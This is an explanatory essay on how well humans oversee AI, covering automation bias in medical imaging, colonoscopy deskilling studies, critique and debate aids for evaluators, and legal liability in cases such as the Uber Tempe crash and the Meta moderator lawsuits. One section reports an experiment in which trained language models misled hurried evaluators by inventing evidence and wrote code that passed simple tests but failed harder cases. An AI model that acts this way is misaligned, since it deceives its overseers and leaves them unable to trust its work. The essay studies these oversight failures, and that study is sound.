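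In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, which avoided the problem of comparing different images. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only three readers at each level, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it is consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that novices are the easiest to mislead.

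Experts may find it harder to catch an AI's misses than its false alarms. If the AI marks a harmless blood vessel on a scan, an expert can look at that spot and recognise it. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has to search the whole image, and may search less carefully because nothing was marked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their professional skill did not prevent the drop, although the researchers had included unusually many AI errors.

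Training people to use AI does not fully protect them from its errors either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six written cases with a language model's advice. The researchers put serious errors into the advice that some of the physicians received on three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In a separate experiment, physicians did about as badly when the researchers attributed wrong advice to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. An overseer who defers to confident colleagues may defer to confident software for the same reason.

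### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Today's senior radiologists learned to read images unaided. The best evidence on whether such a skill survives regular work with AI comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like a growth, and the doctor decides what it is. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

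*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system in place. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

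The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the number of colonoscopies in the study also rose, from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that fatigue or shorter appointments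 could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

Budzyń and colleagues had no record of withdrawal time, the period in which the doctor slowly pulls the camera back and inspects the bowel. This record would have helped to show whether the fall in adenoma detection came from doctors recognising fewer adenomas or from doctors looking less carefully because they had less time.

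The results with AI also give reason to doubt the deskilling explanation. Doctors using AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, this kind of software has typically raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the doctors had only lost some of the skill they used when working alone, the software should have made up for much of the loss. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection in the later examinations, both with and without AI. The doctors may also have relied too much on the software when using it, or it may have been less useful in these centres than in the trials.

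The data show no fall in detection of the most worrying growths. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods, and eight cancers after the software arrived compared with six before. These numbers are too small to rule out a fall.

A newer trial in Norway found no lasting harm from using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, because Norway's national registry does not depend on laboratory results.

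| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group in the Norwegian study did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times their earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval, so the Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss that large.

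The two studies could both be right because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. The less experienced doctors in their study were also still learning. These doctors' last phase took place, on average, about two years after their first colonoscopy in the trial, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

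The Norwegian trial also gives some support to employers who want to use less experienced staff. The software helped the inexperienced doctors and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. The inexperienced doctors had the higher rate in every phase, possibly because they looked more carefully or because they overestimated the size of small growths. However, they were qualified doctors, and each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

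### Evaluators with three minutes

Researchers can control time more easily in a reading test than in a hospital. *QuALITY* (Pang and colleagues, 2022), a set of questions about long stories and articles, gives a rough idea of how much time helps. People who could read the whole text answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, while people who had to skim it under a tight time limit answered only about half correctly. The difference is larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer by skimming.

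In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used the same questions to test people judging an AI's answers. They hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each freelancer saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

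The researchers compared the model's answers before and after training it with a reward model based on human judgements. They tried one reward model built for this task and one built from general preferences about chatbot answers. In a programming version, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run tests on it.

| Task | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
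|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 percentage points |

Training the AI raised the share of its answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly made the answers more accurate. In the first reading test, the evaluators' hit rate fell from 59% to 35%. After training, 58.5% of their judgements were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

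The trained model misled them by inventing evidence or citing only evidence that supported its answer. In the programming task, the students typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing simple tests, and it learned to write programs that passed them but failed on harder cases. Its code also became more difficult to read.

Low pay does not explain these results. The freelancers received $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so someone who took the full three minutes each time would earn $30 an hour if always wrong and $60 if always right. They had good reason to be accurate but did not have time to read the passage. Because Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same three minutes, their experiment does not measure how many more errors the evaluators would have caught in 15 minutes.

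Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed the claim about training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, tracing much of the effect to what they considered bugs. During training, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens, or a few hundred words, before the model saw it, so the model usually could not have known the answer. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers gave both models the full text and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model made the answers more accurate.

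Wen and colleagues replied that many companies cut long texts in this way, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to check it. The critics did not rerun the human evaluations, the programming task or the task-specific reading test. Their objection greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it does less to weaken the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers once the arguments became more persuasive. The models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and a current model would answer many more of these questions correctly.

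### Help from critiques and debates

The case for cheaper overseers is strongest when a second AI helps them. Finding a mistake in a long answer can take expertise and a lot of searching, but confirming one that someone else has pointed out is often easier. If a critic model flags a year in a summary as wrong, the overseer only has to look it up.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022), people who saw a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

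*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested a model trained to criticise computer code. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs because they knew how to read code.

An example shows why that knowledge matters. Take again the cheaper worker who reviews 2,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and who alone catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 20% of the correct outputs. Suppose a critic points out a real flaw in 80% of the wrong outputs and an imaginary one in 25% of the correct ones. If the worker looks only at these criticisms, accepts 90% of the real ones and accepts 20% of the imaginary ones, the results are:

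| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 200 | Correct outputs rejected, of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 120 | 360 |
| Worker who can judge the critic's points | 144 | 90 |
| Worker who accepts every criticism | 160 | 450 |

The last worker adds nothing to the critic's work, so the employer could save the wage. The worker who can judge the critic's points does better on both measures than when working alone, but doesn't look for the 40 errors the critic missed. The eye-tracking study suggests that asking this worker to search for those errors too may help less than expected, because people search less effectively when the machine has flagged nothing.

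In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that an opponent can expose a false claim more easily than a judge can discover it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the *QuALITY* questions. The judges could not read the passage, but the debaters could quote from it, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help.

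Some of that improvement comes from giving the judges information they lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and a stricter comparison, in which a single expert argued for one answer and was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing the single expert. The opponent therefore added something beyond the quotations. The hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no opponent to tell them which evidence the model had made up.

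In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022), people who saw arguments for both answers and a rebuttal of each did about as well as people who saw no arguments. The exchanges were short, and the readers had little time. Debate did help Khan and colleagues' judges, but they had no time limit, so that result doesn't show that debate would help an overseer with 30 seconds per case.

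A more recent test used disputed facts instead of hidden passages. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were up to about ten percentage points more accurate after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after hearing a single adviser. People who began with mistaken beliefs also benefited, but less.

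Many of these differences depend on whether the overseer can check the decisive point. Sánchez suggests something similar for medicine, where AI has improved detection in mammograms and colonoscopies but has done less for open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In one trial with GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, physicians who could consult it scored a median of 76% on complex cases, and physicians without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who could consult it apparently could not tell when its answers were better than their own.

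The debate experiments may therefore make less-skilled oversight look easier than it is. Their judges were "non-experts" because the researchers hid the passage from them, but they could understand the quotations. If two models quote the same contract clause and disagree about what it means, a reviewer who knows no law may pick the one that writes better. Help from AI can make cheaper overseers adequate when they can settle the dispute by checking a quotation or a date, or by running a test, but it is much less reliable when the dispute depends on professional judgement.

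### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic in their August 2026 position paper on AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise AI for long periods lose the skill and critical judgement that supervision requires. They also describe a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve fluent but poor work, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces models whose work is even easier to approve without thought.

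The evidence that people accept wrong suggestions is stronger than the evidence that they gradually lose ability. Dratsch and colleagues found that people accepted wrong suggestions within a single set of 50 mammograms. That shows automation bias in people who had barely used the supposed system, rather than a gradual loss of ability. The two colonoscopy studies come closer to testing gradual loss, but one found a fall that might have had other causes, and the other found no lasting change.

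Wen and colleagues' experiment supports one link in the feedback loop, since a model trained on a flawed imitation of human judgement got better at winning approval without getting much more accurate. But although the evaluators were short of time, they had not lost skills through months of supervision. The objections to the training setup also apply here. No experiment in this group tests the whole loop, from tired overseers to a retrained model and back.

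Mitchell and colleagues also describe experienced developers who assume that an AI agent's code is correct if it passes its tests. This assumption can fail badly, since the model in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and someone must follow its long plan as it unfolds. This difference is real, but it does not prove that people will fail to adapt. The paper also cites developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that recorded less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but neither measures how many of an agent's errors an overseer catches.

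They propose remedies such as having overseers regularly do the task without AI or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. These remedies do not depend on the strongest version of the argument. Even if the Norwegian result is right and experienced doctors lose little skill, regular unaided practice would still help trainees who have never built it.

### From experiments to paid, repetitive work

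In most of these experiments, people judged a few dozen cases and knew that researchers would score their answers. A data rater or content moderator may judge hundreds of items a day for years. Some of these differences would make workers better at catching errors than the participants were, and others would make them worse.

Errors are much rarer in most real work, so overseers probably miss a larger share of them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for a target object in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one in 100 did. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a related concern about mammography, where AI can sort images into groups with more or fewer cancers than usual. Radiologists reading these groups may unconsciously change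 how much evidence they want before calling an image suspicious. In signal detection theory, this would be a change in their criterion, with no change in their skill.

A high rate of planted errors can also exaggerate the harm AI does. Suppose AI slightly improves a reader's decisions in 99 cases and ruins one. An experiment that makes nearly a third of the suggestions wrong will find great harm, even though the AI could be useful in practice. Mammography appears to be an example. A Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, compared AI-supported reading with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every image. With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

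The Swedish clinics reduced the amount of checking but kept the specialists. Their success is good evidence that fewer expert readings can be enough when a machine is good at picking the images that need more attention. The clinics did not replace radiologists with cheaper staff, so their results don't show whether that would work.

Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its warnings were false. The doctors and nurses receiving the warnings were highly skilled, but each saw too few patients at a time to calculate an error rate.

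Motivation probably differs too. Wen and colleagues doubled the payment for a correct answer, which few vendors could do because they seldom know the correct answer in advance. In Faas and colleagues' workshops on checking an AI's grading, some participants preferred to focus on answers that were easy and pleasant to grade. Over a long shift, overseers might drift towards such cases if they can choose their own, or towards whatever is quickest if they have strict targets.

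None of the experiments compared a low-paid worker with a specialist over months of the same job, so an employer cannot use their percentages to judge how well its own overseers perform. The employer can test its overseers by planting known errors in their normal work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Of 20 planted errors, an overseer with a 90% hit rate would catch about 18, and one with a 60% hit rate about 12.

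Planted errors also have drawbacks. They make errors more common, which may keep people more alert than usual. They can also become a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. And they measure how well people catch the machine's real mistakes only if they resemble those mistakes. Anyone can plant a missing word or a wrong date, but it takes a specialist to write a subtle legal or medical error, so a company that has replaced its specialists would have to hire one to test the people who took over the checks.

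## Who is held responsible when the human check fails

Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after its test car killed her in Tempe. The criminal case lasted until 2023, and only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was convicted.

### The Tempe prosecution

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because their office had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not give her reasons. Under Arizona law, convicting a company of a serious crime generally means proving that its directors or senior managers took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it, which is much harder than proving poor supervision.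 Polk also decided eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's management.

Polk sent the question of Vasquez's liability back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury charged her in 2020 with negligent homicide. That felony carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, her conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

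The two charges require different proof. To convict Vasquez of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to show that her negligence caused the death. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, even if no harm results. Her plea to endangerment therefore established that she took a dangerous risk, but not that an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg. Because there was no trial, no jury weighed Uber's share of the blame or Vasquez's explanation that she was using the messaging app Slack for work.

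The prosecutors and the NTSB agreed that Vasquez was at fault. But the NTSB also counted Uber's failings among the causes, and it asked regulators as well as the company to act. In letters sent in December 2019, the NTSB (2019) urged Arizona to require companies to apply before testing and to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. A group of experts would evaluate each application. If Arizona had had this rule in 2017, Uber could not have removed the second person from the car without first explaining how a lone operator would stay alert. The experts might still have approved the plan, but someone outside the company would have examined it.

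In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects to the NTSB's ranking of the causes. He argues that transport investigators tend to call the last event the "probable cause" and earlier decisions contributing factors. He sees the same habit in the often-quoted statistic that human error is involved in 94% of crashes, which counts crashes in which a driver had the last chance to avoid the collision. He would instead ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Uber had months to plan its tests and could have read the research on vigilance, while Vasquez had a few seconds. Green concludes that prosecutors should not have charged her.

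His test is useful, but he applies it unevenly. He says companies must design for ordinary people whose attention wanders, yet he calls Herzberg's decision to cross there probably the major cause of her death, even though ordinary people also cross roads outside crosswalks. Green is right that nobody could watch the same loop 73 times with perfect attention, but Vasquez's decision to stream a show was more than a lapse of attention.

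### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for a machine's failure can fall on the person nearest to it, who barely controlled the system. Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

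Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of cooling water. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and all 228 people on board died. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but the systems had given them confusing information or left them unprepared.

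Vasquez partly fits this description. She did not decide to work alone, to delay the car's braking or to switch off Volvo's emergency system, and nobody was charged over those decisions.

But Vasquez did control where she looked. She knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel, and she could have stopped the car by pressing a pedal. A person who ignores a clear duty is also at fault, even if the employer made the duty hard to perform. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test, and the test's safety depended on the operator doing her job. If working alone excused the operator entirely, nobody in the car would have had any duty to Herzberg.

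Elish's idea still applies if Vasquez was at fault. Holding her responsible for streaming a show does not reduce Uber's responsibility for its staffing and brakes. The criminal case was lopsided because it dealt only with her failure.

The remote assistant who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about an Austin school bus would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone if a child had been hurt. The assistant did not word the question, had no control of the car and may not have known that "No" would send it past the bus. The assistant would bear some responsibility for carelessness, but much less than the company, which made a child's safety depend on one yes-or-no answer.

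### What a vendor changes

In Tempe, Uber hired the operator, trained her, set her hours and designed the car. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause at work, so Uber was the obvious company for Herzberg's family to claim against.

Outsourcing divides an employer's usual roles between companies. Sama signed the employment contracts of Facebook's moderators in Nairobi and paid them, while Meta owned the platform and the software they used. The two companies could agree on who would pay for a failure, but the moderators would not be parties to that agreement. If a moderator sues, Sama may argue that Meta set the working conditions, and Meta may argue that it never employed the moderator.

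People harmed by a post that moderators missed usually have no contract with the vendor and may not know it exists. If they sue Meta, its terms of service send disputes to American courts, where Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post.

A vendor can also be too small to pay for the damage. Suppose a vendor with $5 million in assets makes a mistake that does $50 million of harm. If the victims can't collect from the client, at least $45 million of their losses will go unpaid. Neither company then has a financial reason to prevent harm it will never have to pay for.

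One remedy is to hold the client liable when it controls the work. This would probably cover Waymo, which trains and certifies its vendors' agents in the Philippines and writes the questions they answer. But this rule can discourage good supervision. If a court counts training, quality checks and close instructions as evidence that the client is the real employer, cautious lawyers may advise the client to do less of all three. Making the client liable however little it supervises the vendor would avoid this problem.

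### The moderators' cases against Meta

Since May 2022, Kenyan courts have been considering who employed Facebook's moderators. That month Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting, according to a litigation overview by New York University researcher Nothias (2026).

Meta argued that the Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 the labour court refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because the company offered its products and earned advertising revenue in Kenya. Meta contested the ruling, and Motaung did not get permission to serve the claim abroad until January 2024.

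Meanwhile, Meta had decided to close its moderation hub at Sama, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. In March 2023, a group of 183 moderators brought a second case over their dismissal. They alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the vendor that took over the work, not to hire anyone who had worked at Sama. Moderators from other African countries who lost their jobs could also lose the right to stay in Kenya. BHRRC's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* notes an allegation that they would then lose access to the courts.

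In June 2023 a judge ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care. The labour court also held that Meta was their "true employer", in part because the moderators reviewed posts with Facebook's own software. The court made these rulings before hearing the witnesses at trial, so they do not settle the question.

Mediation began that August with a 21-day limit but failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of buying time. In December 2023 the court declined to hold Meta in contempt, but the judge said the case would have priority if the two sides could not settle, DW reported. Meta lost its appeal over jurisdiction in September 2024.

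The priority did not lead to a quick trial. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reports that the court had promised rulings in both cases for 12 February 2026 but postponed them that day. It issued them in April. The court refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim and summoned a Meta director for cross-examination about her written statement, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators say she misleadingly claimed in the statement that Meta was not involved in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features.

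Her evidence could decide the case, because Meta will struggle to argue that Sama alone was the employer if Meta helped to choose the moderators, watched their work through its software and influenced who lost their jobs. By late April, nearly four years after Motaung sued, the court still had not set a date for the main hearing. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that campaigners were still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November.

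Reports differ on how much the moderators are seeking. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives $1.6 billion, while Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives 25.9 billion shillings, or roughly $200 million. The moderators say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while people doing the same job in other countries earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Paying 185 people $18 instead of $2.20 for 2,000 hours a year would cost about $5.8 million more. An award of $200 million would equal more than 30 years of that difference.

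A large award might persuade companies to spend more on their moderators, but it might also persuade them to leave. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In a similar dispute in Europe, a Spanish union asked a court in September to cancel the redundancies of 2,062 people who had moderated for Meta through the vendor Telus in Barcelona. More than half had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The union calls the layoffs retaliation, but Telus attributed them to the end of its contract with Meta, and the main unions had accepted the redundancy terms.

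Muthoni reports that thirty more former Sama workers have sued in Kenya. Their work included labelling images and audio for AI training, some of which Meta's smart glasses had recorded. They want 100 million shillings each (roughly $775,000) and a ruling that their non-disclosure agreements are void. An exit form barred them from discussing the company or the work for five years. In the moderators' earlier case, Meta denies that it was the employer.

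The non-disclosure agreements affect oversight as well as the workers. A labeller may be the first person to notice that the instructions make no sense or that nobody answers questions about difficult cases. If the agreements stop workers from telling anyone outside the company, regulators and customers may learn about these problems only after a lawsuit.

### A killing in Ethiopia

A third Kenyan case concerns people outside the company who say that failed moderation put them in danger. In late 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook posts identified the chemistry professor Meareg Amare as Tigrayan and linked him to the region's ruling party. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts that a group of men followed him home and shot him dead three weeks after the first post. His son sued Meta in December 2022, together with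 a Kenyan rights group and another Ethiopian whom users had falsely accused.

They allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts and that the company was too slow to remove them. They want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages and cultures. They also want a fund of 1.6 billion for victims, according to Nothias, who does not give the currency.

Meta again argued that the case belonged in the United States. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court disagreed, because Facebook had been running its review centre in Nairobi when the victims sued. Outsourcing the work to Kenya had given Kenyan judges jurisdiction over the company. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped moderating for it three months after the victims sued, so if they had waited until the summer of 2023, they would have needed another argument for suing in Kenya.

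A hearing on whether the victims could add new evidence was due on 12 November 2026. If the case reaches trial, the judges will have to decide how far better moderation would have helped. Gathimba argues that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing posts because it wanted to protect its engagement figures. If so, company policy was mainly at fault, because a skilled Amharic-speaking moderator could have recognised the threat to Meareg and still lacked the authority to remove it.

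### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Lawsuits assign responsibility after something has gone wrong, but a statute can set requirements for the human check beforehand. The European Union's AI Act sets such requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or grade exams.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design each system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could be read to include enough time, but neither article mentions pay or limits how many cases one person may oversee.

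Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty is misplaced because it falls only on the provider, while the bias depends partly on the overseer's motivation and workplace, which the deployer controls. The duty would also be difficult to enforce, because proving that an overseer trusted the machine too much usually requires knowing the right decision. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias, so a provider could comply fully and leave overseers about as biased as before.

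Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards that accompany the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. A standard could, for example, require deployers to test overseers with planted errors. A regulator would learn much more from the results than from a signed record of a training course.

The Act would have changed little in most of the cases described so far. It largely leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval rules, and its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation or translation. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they label their training data, but it sets no qualifications or pay for the labellers.

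The clearest match is Faas and colleagues' experiment on checking an AI's grading of student answers under time pressure. A school that used AI this way to evaluate students would be deploying a high-risk system under the Act. The school would need competent graders, which the experiment had, but a student's lawyer could argue that 15 seconds per answer does not give graders the necessary support. A court would have to decide, because the Act sets no minimum time.

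No court will decide this soon, because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as exam grading, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until those dates, an employer can give AI oversight to an untrained worker without breaching Article 26, although other laws may still apply.

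The AI Act provides for fines but does not give injured people a right to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective system will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. This will make it harder for the manufacturer to shift the whole cost onto an overseer who missed the defect. The directive's rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

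### Complaints and moderators under the Digital Services Act

The EU regulates content moderation separately, through the Digital Services Act. Article 20 gives users the right to complain to a platform about its decisions. The platform must handle these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report their moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support.

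These rules are already in force. They give users in the EU more protection than Meta promised in its March 2026 plan, because the right to an appeal overseen by qualified staff covers single posts as well as disabled accounts.

How much this protects users depends on what "supervision" means. A platform could have a person reread every disputed post, or it could let software decide a million appeals while one manager reviews a weekly sample. The article does not clearly rule out the second arrangement or define "appropriately qualified". In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their side or submit evidence when they appealed. Even a well-qualified reviewer would struggle to recognise satire or a quotation without that context.

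The reporting rules did not prevent TikTok from replacing its Berlin moderators, since a platform may cut its staff as long as it reports the new numbers and qualifications. But if TikTok's contractors know less German or have had less training than the team they replaced, the company cannot lawfully hide this by reporting only an unchanged headcount. Regulators could then ask whether the change increased the risks that large platforms must assess and reduce under the same law.

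The language figures cover only the EU's official languages, so they would not have shown how many moderators Facebook had for Amharic or Tigrinya when users were threatening Meareg Amare.

### Drivers, licensed companies and remote workers

Britain has gone furthest in moving responsibility away from the person in the car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take legal responsibility for how each government-authorised self-driving vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or careless driving that occur while the vehicle is driving itself. That person must still take over when the vehicle gives proper warning and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody on board has that role, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government plans to bring the Act fully into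 force in the second half of 2027.

The Act would probably not have protected Vasquez. Its definition of self-driving excludes vehicles that need a person to watch the road and be ready to intervene immediately. Uber's test car needed such a person, and Ford's BlueCruise does too, so their drivers would remain responsible. The definition usefully prevents companies that sell cars from calling a car self-driving while relying on a human to catch its mistakes. But it leaves safety drivers, whose attention matters most, under the older law.

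If a remote assistant in London wrongly told a driverless taxi to pass a hazard, the Act would let the regulator fine the companies behind the service or suspend their permission to run it. The regulator could also punish a company for withholding safety information, and more severely if someone died as a result. These powers give companies a reason to improve training and question design before an accident.

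Texas traffic law already treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, so Austin's school bus citations concerned Waymo and not an agent in Michigan. The citations may have drawn attention to the problem, but a traffic ticket is a tiny expense for a company of Waymo's size.

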